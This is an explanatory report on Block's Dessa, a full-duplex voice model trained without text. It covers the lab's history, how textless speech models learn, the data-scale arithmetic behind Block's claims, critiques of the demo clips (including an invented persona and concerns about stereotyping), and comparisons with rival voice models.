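This paper is the closest known forerunner of Dessa from the team's years at Block. Many earlier systems first reduced a face or body to a set of marked points, and Mama and colleagues objected that this loses small but very important changes of expression. They let the system learn what to keep. Block made the same kind of objection to transcripts in 2026. Speech models can also use learned codes, called audio tokens, each of which stands for a short slice of sound. Block has not said whether Dessa uses them.

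The next paper, *Efficient-VDVAE* (Hazami, Mama and Thurairatnam, 2022), greatly reduced the memory and time needed to train an existing type of image-generating model. On a standard collection of small pictures, its most compact version used 26 gigabytes of memory where the original used 512, and it finished training in 161 hours instead of 420, with slightly better results. The paper also describes a way to keep training stable when the model processes only a few images at a time, as it must on modest hardware. Four years later the team trained Dessa on a single cabinet of processors. By then it had experience in reducing the hardware that training requires, though nothing shows that it reused these techniques.

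Both papers are basic research with no obvious use in a money app, so Square seems to have given at least some of the team freedom to follow its own interests from early on. The papers do not show what the rest of Dessa's 30 or so employees were doing, and it is unclear whether any of them built the risk management or customer engagement tools that Square had mentioned.

There is no known record of the team's work from 2022 to early 2025. Later papers by the team may exist, but none has been found, and Block's short account of the lab goes straight from the startup to the present.

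In March 2025, Block referred to the team's work again, without naming the team, when it announced that it would be the first company in North America to install NVIDIA's new GB200 systems (Block, 2025). It planned to use them to train "open source generative AI models with novel capabilities in underexplored areas". To show that it was ready, Block mentioned its research on deepfake detection and an early example of "hyper-realistic generated audio". The example is almost certainly RealTalk, though Dessa's engineers made it before Square bought Dessa. Dhanji Prasanna, then Block's chief technology officer, also cited Block's past work on speech models.

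Block trained Dessa on GB200 hardware, so it may well have used part of this installation, but this is unconfirmed. Block also said in 2025 that it had rented clusters of NVIDIA processors for short periods to test ideas before scaling up, so it had more than one place to train a model.

Block named Dessa in an undated advertisement for interns who would graduate between May 2026 and May 2027. It described Dessa as a team for "audacious deep learning moonshots" that avoided incremental projects. The internship was fully remote and involved preparing data and helping to design new generative models. Block did not disclose that the team was working on speech, and listed audio generation only as one kind of experience that would help an applicant. It probably posted the advertisement months before it showed the model.

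In the same advertisement, Block said the team had "a strong focus on open source" and was committed to sharing its work. The team had released code and models with the 2022 paper, but it has so far kept Dessa closed, as it did with RealTalk in 2019.

### The lab in 2026

Thurairatnam leads the lab, which Block calls "(very) small". Its page lists six other researchers, three current interns and two former ones. The table shows the researchers' part in the team's earlier work. It also includes two people who contributed to that work but aren't on the page's 2026 list.

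| Person | RealTalk, 2019 | Speech-to-video paper, 2021 | Image paper, 2022 | Dessa lab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragavan Thurairatnam | co-founder of the startup | author | author | lead |
| Rayhane Mama | maker | author | author | researcher |
| Hashiam Kadhim | maker | author | | researcher |
| Marc Tyndel | | author | | researcher |
| Louay Hazami | | | author | researcher |
| Aydin Polat | | thanked | | researcher |
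| Qi (Alex) Liu | | | | researcher |
| Joe Palermo | maker | | | not listed |
| Cole Clifford | | author | | not listed |

The core of the team has stayed together. Mama and Kadhim have worked with Thurairatnam since at least 2019, and all but one of the seven had some connection with the team by 2022. But most of the startup's people, including the other three founders, are not on the list. They may have left Block or moved to other work there.

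Block says that the lab has built deep learning models since 2012 and generative speech models for "over eight years". The first date is four years before the startup existed, so it must refer to work that some members did elsewhere. The second claim implies that the speech work began before late October 2018, which is plausible for people who showed RealTalk in May 2019. But they may not have worked on speech continuously, since the two known papers from the middle of that period were about generating video and images.

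The lab's direct line to Dorsey probably made a project like this easier. A manager at Cash App with seven researchers to spare would have to weigh an experiment with no release date against features customers were waiting for. Dorsey can approve the experiment himself, give it computing time and wait for results.

The team reports to Dorsey, but that is poor evidence that voice is a priority for Block. It has seven researchers, in a company where Dorsey planned to keep just under 6,000 employees. A chief executive may keep a small team close because the company's future depends on it or because its work interests him, and Block listed curiosity first among its reasons for making Dessa. Dorsey also prefers few layers of management, so reporting to him may mean less at Block than it would elsewhere. Block has not said when the arrangement began, so it could have come before the decision to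 build a voice model or resulted from it.

Stronger evidence would be a budget, a large round of hiring or a product team told to use the model, and Block has announced none of these. Until it does, the lab depends heavily on Dorsey's interest, because a team that earns no revenue and serves no product has few other defenders if its sponsor leaves or turns to something else.

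## How can a model learn to talk from sound alone?

A model can learn to talk from sound alone by repeatedly predicting the next moment of recorded speech. Researchers usually build such a model from three parts. A codec turns sound into audio tokens drawn from a fixed set of codes, a network learns to predict the next tokens from the earlier ones, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into sound. Block has not published Dessa's architecture, so Dessa may work differently, but this is the best-documented way to build a model like it.

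### From sound to tokens and back

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 24,000 for each second. A network that predicted one number at a time would learn little about language, because each number is almost the same as its neighbour and a "hello" contains roughly ten thousand of them. Developers therefore train a codec first. Its encoder compresses each slice of sound into one or more codes, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original sound from them. The better the rebuilt sound has to be, the more the codes must preserve, including the pitch, loudness and voice as well as which speech sound the person made. The Dessa team's 2021 video system compressed pictures into codes in much the same way.

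The network then trains on the codes. Suppose a recording begins with codes 17, 803, 803 and 42. The network receives the first three and assigns each code in the set a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the network to give 42 a higher probability. Over billions of these adjustments, the network learns which sounds tend to follow each other, and later which words do. After "I'd like a cup of", the sound of "tea" is far more likely than the sound of "tree", and the network can learn this even though nobody has labeled the words in the recordings.

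To speak, the network picks a code according to the probabilities it has predicted, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. The decoder turns the growing sequence into sound. Because each pick involves some chance, the same question can get different answers, or the same answer in a different tone.

Choosing what the codes should preserve is hard. Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) built the first complete system of this kind, described in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, using sets of only 50, 100 or 200 codes. They took the output of encoders trained on unlabelled audio, sorted it into groups of similar sounds, and gave each group a code. Such codes mostly identify speech sounds, which makes words easier to learn, but they lose much of the tone. A codec, whose codes are learned by rebuilding the sound faithfully, keeps the tone, but the network then has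 to find the words among much more detail.

Dessa needs both if it hears sarcasm and sadness, as Block says. One solution is to use several codes for each slice. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, November 2026), a system from Meta, takes codes from six layers of one encoder, because some layers are better at separating similar sounds and others at capturing meaning. The main network combines the six codes into one step, and a smaller network then predicts the next six one after another, so that they fit together. A conversational model also needs at least some codes that capture prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. GSLM2 concentrates on words and speech sounds and does not explicitly preserve prosody, so it might well miss the stress on "she" in Block's sentence about the stolen code.

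Some researchers avoid tokens altogether. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026), Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues at Apple trained a network to gradually clean up random noise until it became speech. In their main experiments, the network received ten seconds of a conversation and produced the next thirty seconds all at once. That design would need changes to react to a person who interrupts after five seconds.

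### What two separate tracks teach

A network can learn to produce a monologue just by predicting the next sound. To teach it conversation, researchers prefer recordings with each speaker on a separate track, so that it can learn what one person does while the other is talking.

In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (2022), Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues trained dGSLM, the first model to generate natural-sounding dialogue that was textless, meaning built without transcripts, other written text or a starting model trained on text. It has two linked networks, one for each speaker's track, and each can use information from the other. They trained it on the Fisher collection, about 2,000 hours of phone calls between randomly paired strangers who had been given a topic. The model produced speech and laughter on both tracks at once, and took turns more fluidly than a cascade. Later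 designs use a single network. *NTPP* (2025) predicts the two speakers' next tokens as a pair, and one of the comparison systems in *TurnGuide* (2025) alternates between tokens from the two tracks.

The network can learn backchannels, such as a listener's "mm-hm", from this training without a rule for when to produce them. In a recording where one person tells a story and the other mostly listens, the listener's track is nearly all silence, with an occasional "mm-hm" as the storyteller reaches the end of a clause. After training on many such recordings, the network gives "mm-hm" a higher probability at those moments and silence a higher probability elsewhere.

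For a live conversation, the developer replaces one of the tracks with microphone input. Several times a second, the network takes in the newest slice of the caller's speech and produces a slice of its own. It doesn't have to detect the end of the caller's turn before making a sound, so both can speak at once.

The network learns to handle interruptions in the same way. In real calls, people generally keep talking after the other person says "yeah", but trail off after "no, wait". A network trained on both tracks can learn that difference from the sounds and their context. *DuplexSLA* (2026), a model that works in chunks of 160 milliseconds, explicitly labels what the caller has just done. It goes silent within a few chunks after an "interrupt" label and keeps talking after a "backchannel" label.

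Developers can imitate some of this with a cascade. In *DuplexCascade* (2026), the language model produces a special marker when a backchannel seems due, and the system plays a random clip from a prepared set. The timing may be good, but a random "uh-huh" could sound cheerful in the middle of a sad story. A model that generates its own backchannels can match them to what it has just heard.

*Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) found that these networks do learn human timing, at least partly. From the internal activity of two full-duplex models, PersonaPlex and the smaller F-Actor, the researchers could predict when a person would backchannel. But the models produced backchannels less often and at worse moments than those predictions would have allowed. When the researchers added a small component that forced a backchannel whenever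 the predicted probability was high enough, listeners rated the results about as highly as real ones. Block says Dessa learned when to say "yeah!" or "ooh" from real conversation. This result makes that claim plausible, but it doesn't show how often Dessa gets the timing right.

Good timing also depends on understanding. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts a set of full-duplex tests to French, predicts that a model's handling of pauses will transfer fairly easily to a new language, since it mostly requires detecting silence. It predicts that the handling of interruptions will transfer worst, because the model has to understand the new request and change its response.

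Suitable recordings are scarce. MetaVoice, a company that sells voice AI, says that almost all conversational audio mixes the speakers into one track, and it has developed software to separate them. Developers can also collect new recordings. For its Hindi model *Human-1*, Josh Talks used 26,000 hours of spontaneous conversation from 14,695 speakers, about thirteen times as much as the Fisher collection. Another option is to save the two-track recordings for the end of training. *NTPP* first used about 140,000 hours of ordinary speech, then 2,200 hours of Fisher calls to teach conversation.

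Block may have done something similar. It says it used "nothing but human conversation", which seems to exclude audiobooks, but not podcasts or other recordings with the speakers mixed together. Block's website plays the demos as two synchronised tracks, which fits a two-track model, but Block could have recorded any voice assistant this way.

### Why a spoken word is harder to learn than a written one

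Block says that a spoken word takes thousands of times more bytes than the same word in text, and a calculation from ordinary assumptions supports this. At 24,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample, a second of speech takes 48,000 bytes. A person who speaks 150 words a minute takes 0.4 seconds to say each word, or 19,200 bytes. The same word in English text takes about six bytes, including the space after it, so speech takes about 3,200 times as much data.

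A codec removes most of this before the network starts to learn. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that use 100 audio tokens a second, or 40 tokens a word. If each token is one of 2,048 codes, it takes 11 bits to store, so the whole word takes 55 bytes, only about nine times as much as the written word.

The length of the sequence is harder to solve. A language model uses about four text tokens for every three words, so 40 audio tokens a word is 30 times as many. Ramapuram and colleagues, who assume faster speech and 80 slices a second, estimate 20 times as many. A ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute takes about 2,000 tokens as text and 60,000 as a single audio track. If a caller mentions a sister at the start and says "she" near the end, the network has to connect the two across all the sound in between.

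Grouping eight tokens into each step would reduce those 60,000 tokens to 7,500 steps for the main network, still nearly four times as long as the text. Other researchers have tried units as long as a syllable or a word. Higuchi and colleagues point out that these longer units can improve a model's grasp of sentences but may make similar words harder to tell apart.

Speech also varies more than text. "Tea" is always typed with the same three letters, but, as Block points out, no two recordings of the word are identical. A good encoder must treat them as the same word while distinguishing "tea" from "key". Researchers test this by checking whether an encoder places two recordings of the same short sound closer to each other than to a recording of a slightly different sound. GSLM2's encoder gets this wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% for its predecessor. GSLM2's error rate is somewhat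 higher when the recordings come from different speakers. Its encoder learned from 960 hours of speech without text, so Block could plausibly have trained its own. Block's claim that it used no pretrained models implies that it did.

### What textless models had achieved before Dessa

Researchers measure how much language a textless model has learned by giving it pairs of recordings and checking which one it assigns a higher probability. One test pairs a real word with an invented one that sounds like English. Another pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a third pairs the correct ending of a short story with an ending from a different story. Random guessing would score 50%. The table gives results that Higuchi and colleagues collected or produced, including those for a text model of similar size that they trained on the written version of the same audiobooks.

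| Model | Parameters | Hours of speech | Real words | Grammar | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 6,000 | 64.8% | 54.2% | 66.6% |
| Cuervo and Marxer, 2024 | 823 million | 160,000 | not given | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Moshi, speech-only version, 2024 | 7 billion | 7 million | 74.8% | 59.9% | 80.9% |
| GSLM2 on audiobooks, 2026 | 1.2 billion | 60,000 | 79.3% | 71.8% | 84.5% |
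| GSLM2 on conversation, 2026 | 6.5 billion | 6 million | 80.7% | 72.9% | 90.5% |
| Text model on the same audiobooks | 1.2 billion | transcripts of 60,000 | 83.8% | 71.5% | 89.2% |

The 2021 model could barely tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The obvious remedy was more data and a larger network, as had worked for text. Cuervo and Marxer tested how far this would go by training speech models of different sizes on different amounts of data and extending the trend. Ramapuram and colleagues use the same kind of analysis, and write the prediction error L of a model with N parameters and D units of training data as

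L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the error that remains no matter how large the model and the dataset become. The exponents α, β and γ determine how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. If they are small, each further improvement takes far more data and computing than the last.

Cuervo and Marxer found that speech models improve predictably, but so slowly that matching the language skills of large text models could take orders of magnitude more computing. Ramapuram and colleagues think this may be too pessimistic, because the study kept the same training settings at every scale. But their own model, which had 16 billion parameters and was trained on tens of millions of hours of conversation, struggled to stay coherent for long, though it generated expressive speech in several voices and languages. They compare the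 language ability of speech-only models with that of a three- or four-year-old child. They concluded in April 2026 that making these models larger was impractical unless developers added text, found a new method or found a better way of representing speech.

Seven months later, GSLM2 introduced a better representation. Trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, it slightly beat the text model on grammar and came close on the other two tests. It also beat the speech-only version of Moshi with less than a hundredth of the data. But on a harder test of grammatical agreement that often uses rare words, it scored 69.9%, well below the text model's 85.4%.

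Models still learn far more efficiently from text than from speech. Higuchi and colleagues estimate that earlier speech models needed about 10,000 times more data to match a text model, and that GSLM2 needs about 100 times more. On that estimate, GSLM2 would need roughly 600 million hours of speech to match a text model trained on transcripts of 6 million hours.

None of these studies contradicts Block's claim that Dessa was the first model of its kind. Nguyen and colleagues' model was textless and had two tracks, but it generated both sides of a conversation rather than talking to a person. The scaling studies tested whether models had learned language but did not test whether anyone could chat with them. *NTPP* calls its approach textless because it needs no text aligned with the speech. Block says it trained Dessa from scratch without text, which is a stricter condition.

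### How Moshi uses text

Défossez and colleagues introduced Kyutai's Moshi, the best-known full-duplex model, in 2024. They relied on text in two ways. They started with a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on text, then trained it on about 7 million hours of speech. They also had Moshi predict the words it was about to say, as text, slightly ahead of the matching sound. They called this the model's inner monologue.

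Moshi works in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step, its codec turns the user's speech into eight tokens, one mainly for the content and seven for the details of the sound. The main network combines these with Moshi's own previous tokens to predict the next piece of text, which may be blank because a word usually lasts several steps. A smaller network then produces eight audio tokens for Moshi's voice. The text guides the choice of words, and separate tracks for the user's and Moshi's audio let Moshi listen as it speaks. *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement* (2026) contrasts this unified design with full-duplex systems that use separate parts for listening and speaking.

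Défossez and colleagues also tried training without text. Higuchi and colleagues reproduced results from a harder story test, where the wrong ending is superficially plausible. The speech-only version scored 56.9%. Starting from a text model raised this to 58.7%, and training on both text and speech raised it to 60.8%. But the score for recognising real words fell from 74.8% to 72.6%.

These differences are small, and they may understate what text contributes to a conversation. When Higuchi and colleagues tested PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA built for conversation, it scored 65.4% on real words and 54.9% on grammar, well below the speech-only Moshi. People can still hold a structured conversation with PersonaPlex. The tests measure to which recording a model assigns a higher probability, and a developer can make a model much better at answering people without raising its test scores.

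### How much speech is "hundreds of times fewer words"?

Block made this comparison with large language models in general, without naming one or saying how many hundreds. The choice of model matters most, because training sets vary so much in size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on about 300 billion text tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion, 50 times as many.

GPT-3 learned from about 225 billion words, counting three words for every four tokens. One three-hundredth of that is 750 million words. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so Dessa would have needed about 83,000 hours. The table shows the same calculation for Llama 2 (a 2023 Meta model) and Llama 3, and for a ratio of 500 instead of 300.

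| Text model used for comparison | Text tokens | Words | Hours if Dessa used 300 times fewer | Hours if Dessa used 500 times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 225 billion | 83,000 | 50,000 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 560,000 | 330,000 |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 11.25 trillion | 4.2 million | 2.5 million |

The claim would be true if Dessa's training data were anywhere from roughly 80,000 hours to well over 2 million. The speed of speech makes much less difference. At three words a second, the rate Ramapuram and colleagues assume, every figure in the table would fall by a sixth.

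The low end of the range, about 80,000 hours, is not much more than the audiobook collection that researchers commonly use, and a model that learned to converse from so little audio would be a striking advance. The high end, a few million hours, would be in line with Moshi and GSLM2, and Block's achievement would then be how it used the data rather than how little it needed. The higher figures seem more likely because a current language model is the more natural comparison for an announcement made in 2026, but Block has not confirmed this.

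The claim also does not show that speech is an efficient way to learn language. Large language models use trillions of words because their developers want them to write code, discuss law and answer questions in many languages. Block concedes part of this when it jokes that the models also have to learn C++. A fairer comparison would be based on how many words a text model needs to reach Dessa's level of language, and the evidence from GSLM2 suggests it would probably need far fewer.

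Block's comparison with babies has a similar weakness. A child awake for twelve hours a day has been awake for about 13,000 hours by age three. Even if somebody had been talking the whole time, that would be less than a sixth of 83,000 hours. Children also see what people are talking about, and get an answer when they speak. If Block's account is accurate, Dessa shows that a machine can learn to talk without reading, but not that it learns as a baby does.

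### What a model gains and loses without text

Block attributes Dessa's laughter, timing and feeling to the absence of text, but much of this comes from working directly in sound, which Moshi and PersonaPlex also do. Nguyen and colleagues compared their textless model with a cascade, so their result does not show that it would beat a speech-to-speech model that used some text. A good test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same conversations, one with text and one without, and ask listeners which was more expressive. No such comparison involving Dessa is public.

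Leaving out text could still help. Developers usually get transcripts from a speech recogniser, which may skip laughs, sighs and half-finished words. NVIDIA's synthetic conversations began as written text, so they could include only the hesitations that a language model and a speech synthesiser added. A textless model can learn from the raw recording, which includes all the sounds people made. It can also learn a language that has no written form, as Higuchi and colleagues point out.

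A textless model can also learn emotion without labels. According to the Chinese technology report *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (IT之家, 2026), speech systems such as ElevenLabs v4 use written tags to control emotion, and it is unclear whether Dessa uses some kind of tag internally. Block's statement that it used no text would rule out written tags, but not learned codes that happened to correlate with emotion.

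Factual knowledge is what a model most clearly loses by learning from sound alone. Most voice systems get their facts from a language model, IT之家 notes, and Dessa has no such source. People often talk about films, food and their families, so a model can learn a lot about these from conversation. They seldom recite tax thresholds or the steps for resetting a card reader, and when they do, they may get them wrong. Ramapuram and colleagues say that general knowledge is hard to learn from sound because speech has no equivalent of Wikipedia, a large, carefully edited source dense with information.

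Several researchers have responded by adding text back to improve the content of speech-only dialogue. *SLIDE* (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the next part of a dialogue, converted the words into speech sounds, and used a model like Nguyen and colleagues' to generate the spoken dialogue from them. *TurnGuide* mixes text into each turn to make full-duplex speech more meaningful.

Training without text probably weakens reasoning too, although the evidence is less direct. On the story test with plausible wrong endings, the largest GSLM2 model scored only 63.2%. Small models that used text did no better, so the lack of text cannot be the whole explanation. But a developer who starts with a strong text model gets whatever reasoning it has learned, and Block gave up that advantage. Text models also often answer difficult questions by writing out intermediate steps. A textless model would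 have to generate those steps as sound, at dozens of tokens a word, and casual conversation would provide few examples of such methodical reasoning for it to learn from.

The third drawback is that developers can't control Dessa with written instructions, because it can't process text. PersonaPlex, by contrast, learned to follow role prompts from conversations paired with them. Block says Dessa gets louder when someone asks it to speak up, so it can follow at least some spoken requests. A developer might also play it a recorded briefing before a call. But people in ordinary conversation rarely listen to a page of rules and then follow them for ten minutes, so Dessa would have had little chance to learn to do this.

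Text also gives a voice model a simple way to operate other software. *DuplexSLA* reserves up to ten text tokens for labels and actions in every 160-millisecond chunk, on a channel the caller does not hear. A textless model would need a similar channel, or a separate speech recogniser to work out which actions the model had just said it would take.

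## What has Dessa been shown to do, and how does it compare with rival voice models?

In Block's recordings, Dessa laughs, interrupts and sounds moved at about the moments a person would. It also loses track of a simple guessing game and mistakes a speaker for a footballer. Because Block chose all of these recordings, they give a good idea of Dessa at its best but little indication of how often it performs that well. Several rival models can also listen and talk at once. There are published test scores for some of them, but Block has published none for Dessa.

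### What happens in the recordings

Block describes six conversations on its announcement page, and Ragavan Thurairatnam posted others on X. Block says these are live recordings and that the words, timing, voice and personality all come from Dessa, with nobody steering it.

In the first clip, somebody talks to Dessa about its release, and Dessa laughs as soon as something is funny instead of waiting for the sentence to end. A cascade would struggle to do this, because its language model receives the joke only after the speaker has stopped. Block's claim that other models "wait for you to finish" is too broad, since any full-duplex model could in principle laugh early. Dessa also gets louder when the person asks it to speak up. The training recordings probably contained plenty of examples of this, because people raise their voices when a friend can't hear them. When Block writes "Nobody taught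 it that," it presumably means that nobody wrote a rule or prepared special examples.

In the second clip, a woman forgets the title of a film, and Dessa finishes her sentence by supplying it before she remembers. This required good timing, but Dessa also had to identify the film from what she had said so far. The clip is the best evidence in the set that Dessa learned facts as well as manners from recorded speech. However, people often talk about films, so one correct title is weak evidence that Dessa learned facts about less common subjects.

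Dessa also gets things wrong. In another recording Block shared, it called the person it was talking to Ronaldo, the Brazilian footballer (林, 2026, *Block推Dessa全雙工語音AI 純語音訓練模擬真人對話*).

In the third clip, about an anniversary surprise, Dessa gasps "oh my god" under its breath and then answers with, in Block's words, "what sounds like teary gratitude". Two more clips show its range of intonation and speed, and its tone when it gives life advice, which Block thinks is genuinely empathetic.

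These three clips are good evidence that Dessa can express emotion, but weaker evidence that it can hear emotion, which Block's safety argument depends on. Somebody who announces a surprise or describes a problem usually makes the feeling plain in words, so a model could respond warmly from the words alone. A better test would be to say "I'm fine, carry on" once cheerfully and once in tears, and compare the replies. Block could also repeat its own sentence about the stolen CUDA code, stressing a different word each time, but it describes no clip of either test.

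In a clip from X, a Block intern thinks of everyday objects, and Dessa guesses two in a row correctly, each on its first try. If the intern was equally likely to choose any of 20 objects and gave no clues, Dessa would do this by luck only once in 400 attempts on average. The result would be much less surprising if the intern gave a helpful clue, or if the clip was the best of many recorded rounds.

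Caffier reports that Dessa keeps guessing after the intern tells it that it has won. A player of this game has to track very little beyond whether the round is over. In recordings of people playing, one guess usually follows another, so a model can learn to sound like a player without following the state of the game. The same weakness would be a problem in any conversation with a task to finish. To its credit, Block published the clip with the mistake in it.

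In the last clip on the page, Dessa talks to GPT-Live-1, an OpenAI voice model, about films by Christopher Nolan and Bryan Singer. 林 and Caffier both found Dessa the more natural speaker, and Caffier thought ChatGPT sounded "downright robotic" beside it. But Block chose the opponent and the excerpt, and it notes that OpenAI has neither reviewed nor endorsed Dessa. OpenAI also built its model to be a helpful assistant, and an assistant that sighed and gossiped like a friend might sound more human but be worse at its job. The clip is therefore evidence of how Dessa sounds, but little evidence of which model people would rather use.

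### The invented life story and the reaction to it

In another of Thurairatnam's posts, Dessa uses a different voice, with what Caffier calls the unmistakable cadence of an African American man. Asked how he is doing, the speaker says he is good but tired because he has to go to work and pick produce, then talks about his new baby boy, whom he and his wife are calling Darius Johnson. IT之家, describing what is probably the same clip, says the voice also sounds weary.

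None of this is true, since Dessa has no job, wife or son. Dessa learned only from recordings of people talking to each other, and people who are asked "how are you?" often mention work or family. It answers the same way, and has to invent the details. Few people in the recordings would have had reason to say that they were machines, so Dessa had little chance to learn to say that it is one. Block could teach it to with further training.

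Caffier also found it odd that the newborn was not mentioned as a reason for the tiredness. Both details are normal in a friendly chat, but a real father would probably have connected them.

Caffier wrote that readers could guess what sort of replies the post got. The likely objection is that a company had imitated a Black man's voice for a demonstration and given him a tiring manual job and a stereotyped way of speaking. A similar dispute broke out three weeks later over Emma, a lifelike AI avatar from Nuance Labs with the image, expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman. Hill (2026) reported the backlash in *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*. Digital blackface means using Black people's images, voices or mannerisms online as a kind of costume.

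Block is at least partly responsible for this character because people there listened to the result and decided to publish it. In its defence, Block could say that nobody designed the character, since Dessa selects its own voice and personality. The range of voices also has some value. Many Americans speak African American English, and a model that always sounded like a newsreader would deserve criticism for leaving out the way they speak.

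The more serious concern is whether Dessa invents different kinds of lives for speakers with different accents. Block could check this by asking Dessa the same opening question several hundred times in each voice and counting the jobs, incomes and families it invents. If Dessa gave the Black voices jobs picking produce and the others office jobs, it would have learned a stereotype from its recordings. A single clip can't settle this. Block has not published such a test, and the press has not reported any reply from the company to the objections.

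Other reactions were mixed. The News International's *Jack Dorsey's Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren't happy* (2026) is more balanced than its headline and says that some users loved the model. Laidlaw wrote that Dessa impresses "until it tries to figure out what to say". Both Laidlaw's criticism and the praise come from people who had listened to recordings, and none of the critics describes having talked to Dessa.

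### What selected recordings can establish

If Block's account of the clips is accurate, they show that Dessa can do these things, because it did each of them at least once. That is a useful result for a research project, since many people would have doubted that a model that doesn't rely on text could follow a conversation about films at all.

The clips don't show how often Dessa succeeds. If only one conversation in ten goes well, a team that records 60 will have about six good ones, enough to fill a page like Block's. A model that succeeds nine times in ten could produce the same page. Block has not said how many conversations it recorded or how it chose among them.

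The choice of speakers matters too, because the intern in the guessing game works at Block, and colleagues of the people who built a model soon learn what it handles well. A stranger might mumble, change the subject or call from a noisy street. SmartArena's *Block ukázal hlasovú AI Dessa trénovanú bez textu* (2026) adds that a smooth rhythm can hide a factual error, and that a slower reply need not mean worse understanding. People who hear a well-timed "yeah" tend to assume that the other party has understood.

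林 reports that Thurairatnam has called Dessa the "GPT-3 moment" for speech. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, persuaded many researchers that large text models could do far more than expected. OpenAI published GPT-3's results on dozens of tests and soon gave access to outside developers, whose discoveries did much to make its reputation. Block has done neither with Dessa, though 林 and SmartArena both say it has opened a public waiting list.

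### Is Dessa the first of its kind?

Block claims that Dessa is, "as far as we know", the first model to learn "only from human speech" and hold a live, "realistic" conversation with a person. Each of these three conditions excludes some earlier models.

The first condition excludes the best-known full-duplex models. Moshi began as a text model, and NVIDIA trained PersonaPlex on conversations written by language models. The condition also excludes models that learned from large amounts of real talk but were built partly on text, such as Josh Talks' Hindi model, Human-1. Its developers adapted it from Moshi and gave it a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces of written Hindi.

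The second condition excludes most textless models, because their developers did not report live conversations with them. Meta's GSLM2 also came out after Dessa.

The remaining model is dGSLM, Nguyen and colleagues' two-track model, which originally generated both sides of a conversation. In 2025, Lin, Lian and colleagues had it respond to recorded speakers instead, in a test called Full-Duplex-Bench. It replied about a third of a second after a speaker finished, which is close to human timing. But when speakers interrupted it, its answers scored only 0.2 out of 5 for relevance.

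The claim depends largely on what "realistic" means. If the replies have to make sense, dGSLM fails and Dessa, judging by the clips, passes at least some of the time. But Block doesn't define the word, and a strict judge could object that Dessa kept guessing after it had won, which people don't do.

The speech-only version of Moshi might also have had a claim to be first if Kyutai had given it the conversational training that the main model received, but there is no sign that Kyutai did.

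The claim is probably true of publicly known models, and "as far as we know" allows for the possibility that another laboratory has built something similar without announcing it. The claim is narrower than it sounds, since it concerns how Dessa learned and not how good it is. Dorsey also claims that Dessa is the most authentic full-duplex speech model ever built, but showing that would require comparing it with the others, and one clip with GPT-Live-1 isn't enough.

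### How the rivals differ

Being full-duplex no longer sets a model apart. OpenAI released GPT-Live earlier in 2026, and IT之家 says it can also listen while it speaks. ChatGPT has had a voice mode that takes in audio directly since 2024, so The News International was out of date when it said that ChatGPT, unlike Dessa, turns speech into text before replying.

It is easy to mistake a voice system that users can interrupt for a full-duplex one. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *PersonaPlex marks a shift from dictation to conversation*, explained the difference in January using Google's Gemini Live and the ChatGPT voice mode of the time. Both went quiet immediately when a user interrupted, mostly because a fast detector noticed a voice and cut off the sound. In a full-duplex model, the caller's speech continues to shape the answer while the model talks, so a worried "wait" and a cheerful "right" can have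 different effects. Hoeijmakers did not consider the detector a flaw, since it is cheaper, more stable and easier to control. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-Live, and Google may have changed Gemini Live as well.

ElevenLabs competes with Dessa less directly. Its v4 model reads written text aloud, so a business that wants it to hold a conversation has to build a cascade around it.

The closest precedent for the public reaction to Dessa is the response to a demonstration that Sesame, an American startup, released in early 2025. Its two voices, Maya and Miles, startled people, and unlike Block, Sesame let anyone talk to them. Sesame's speech model took the words from a language model and used the sound of the conversation so far to decide how to say them. The company published a small version of the model a few weeks later and said it still had to build full-duplex conversation.

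Block says Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro. This is less unusual than it seems, because Kyutai published Moshi's weights in 2024, along with a version that runs on Apple laptops. Dessa may well sound better, though. PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA built on Moshi and published in January 2026, lets users choose the voice and role. Block says Dessa picks its own. If so, users cannot rely on getting the same character twice.

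NVIDIA has another open full-duplex model, VoiceChat. 林's outlet, 商傳媒, reported on 12 October 2026 that NVIDIA had opened up a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time, which may have been VoiceChat or a newer version of it. NVIDIA's listed training data for VoiceChat is very different from Dessa's. It includes written chatbot conversations, audiobooks, studio recordings, examples of operating other software, and the Fisher phone calls that Nguyen and colleagues used for dGSLM.

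| Model | Relies on text | Full-duplex | Weights published | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessa | no, according to Block | yes | no | MacBook Pro M4 Max or better, according to Block |
| GPT-Live-1 | almost certainly | yes | no | OpenAI's servers |
| Gemini Live | yes | not in January 2026 | no | Google's servers |
| ElevenLabs v4 | yes, it reads text aloud | no | no | ElevenLabs' servers |
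| Sesame's 2025 model | yes | no | small version only | Sesame's servers, or the user's computer for the small version |
| Moshi | yes | yes | yes | the user's computer, including some laptops |
| PersonaPlex | yes | yes | yes | the user's computer |
| NVIDIA VoiceChat | yes | yes | yes | NVIDIA hardware |

The first column is the only one in which Dessa differs from every other model in the table, and it describes how Block made Dessa. Learning without text benefits users only if it makes the conversation better.

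### How researchers measure a conversation

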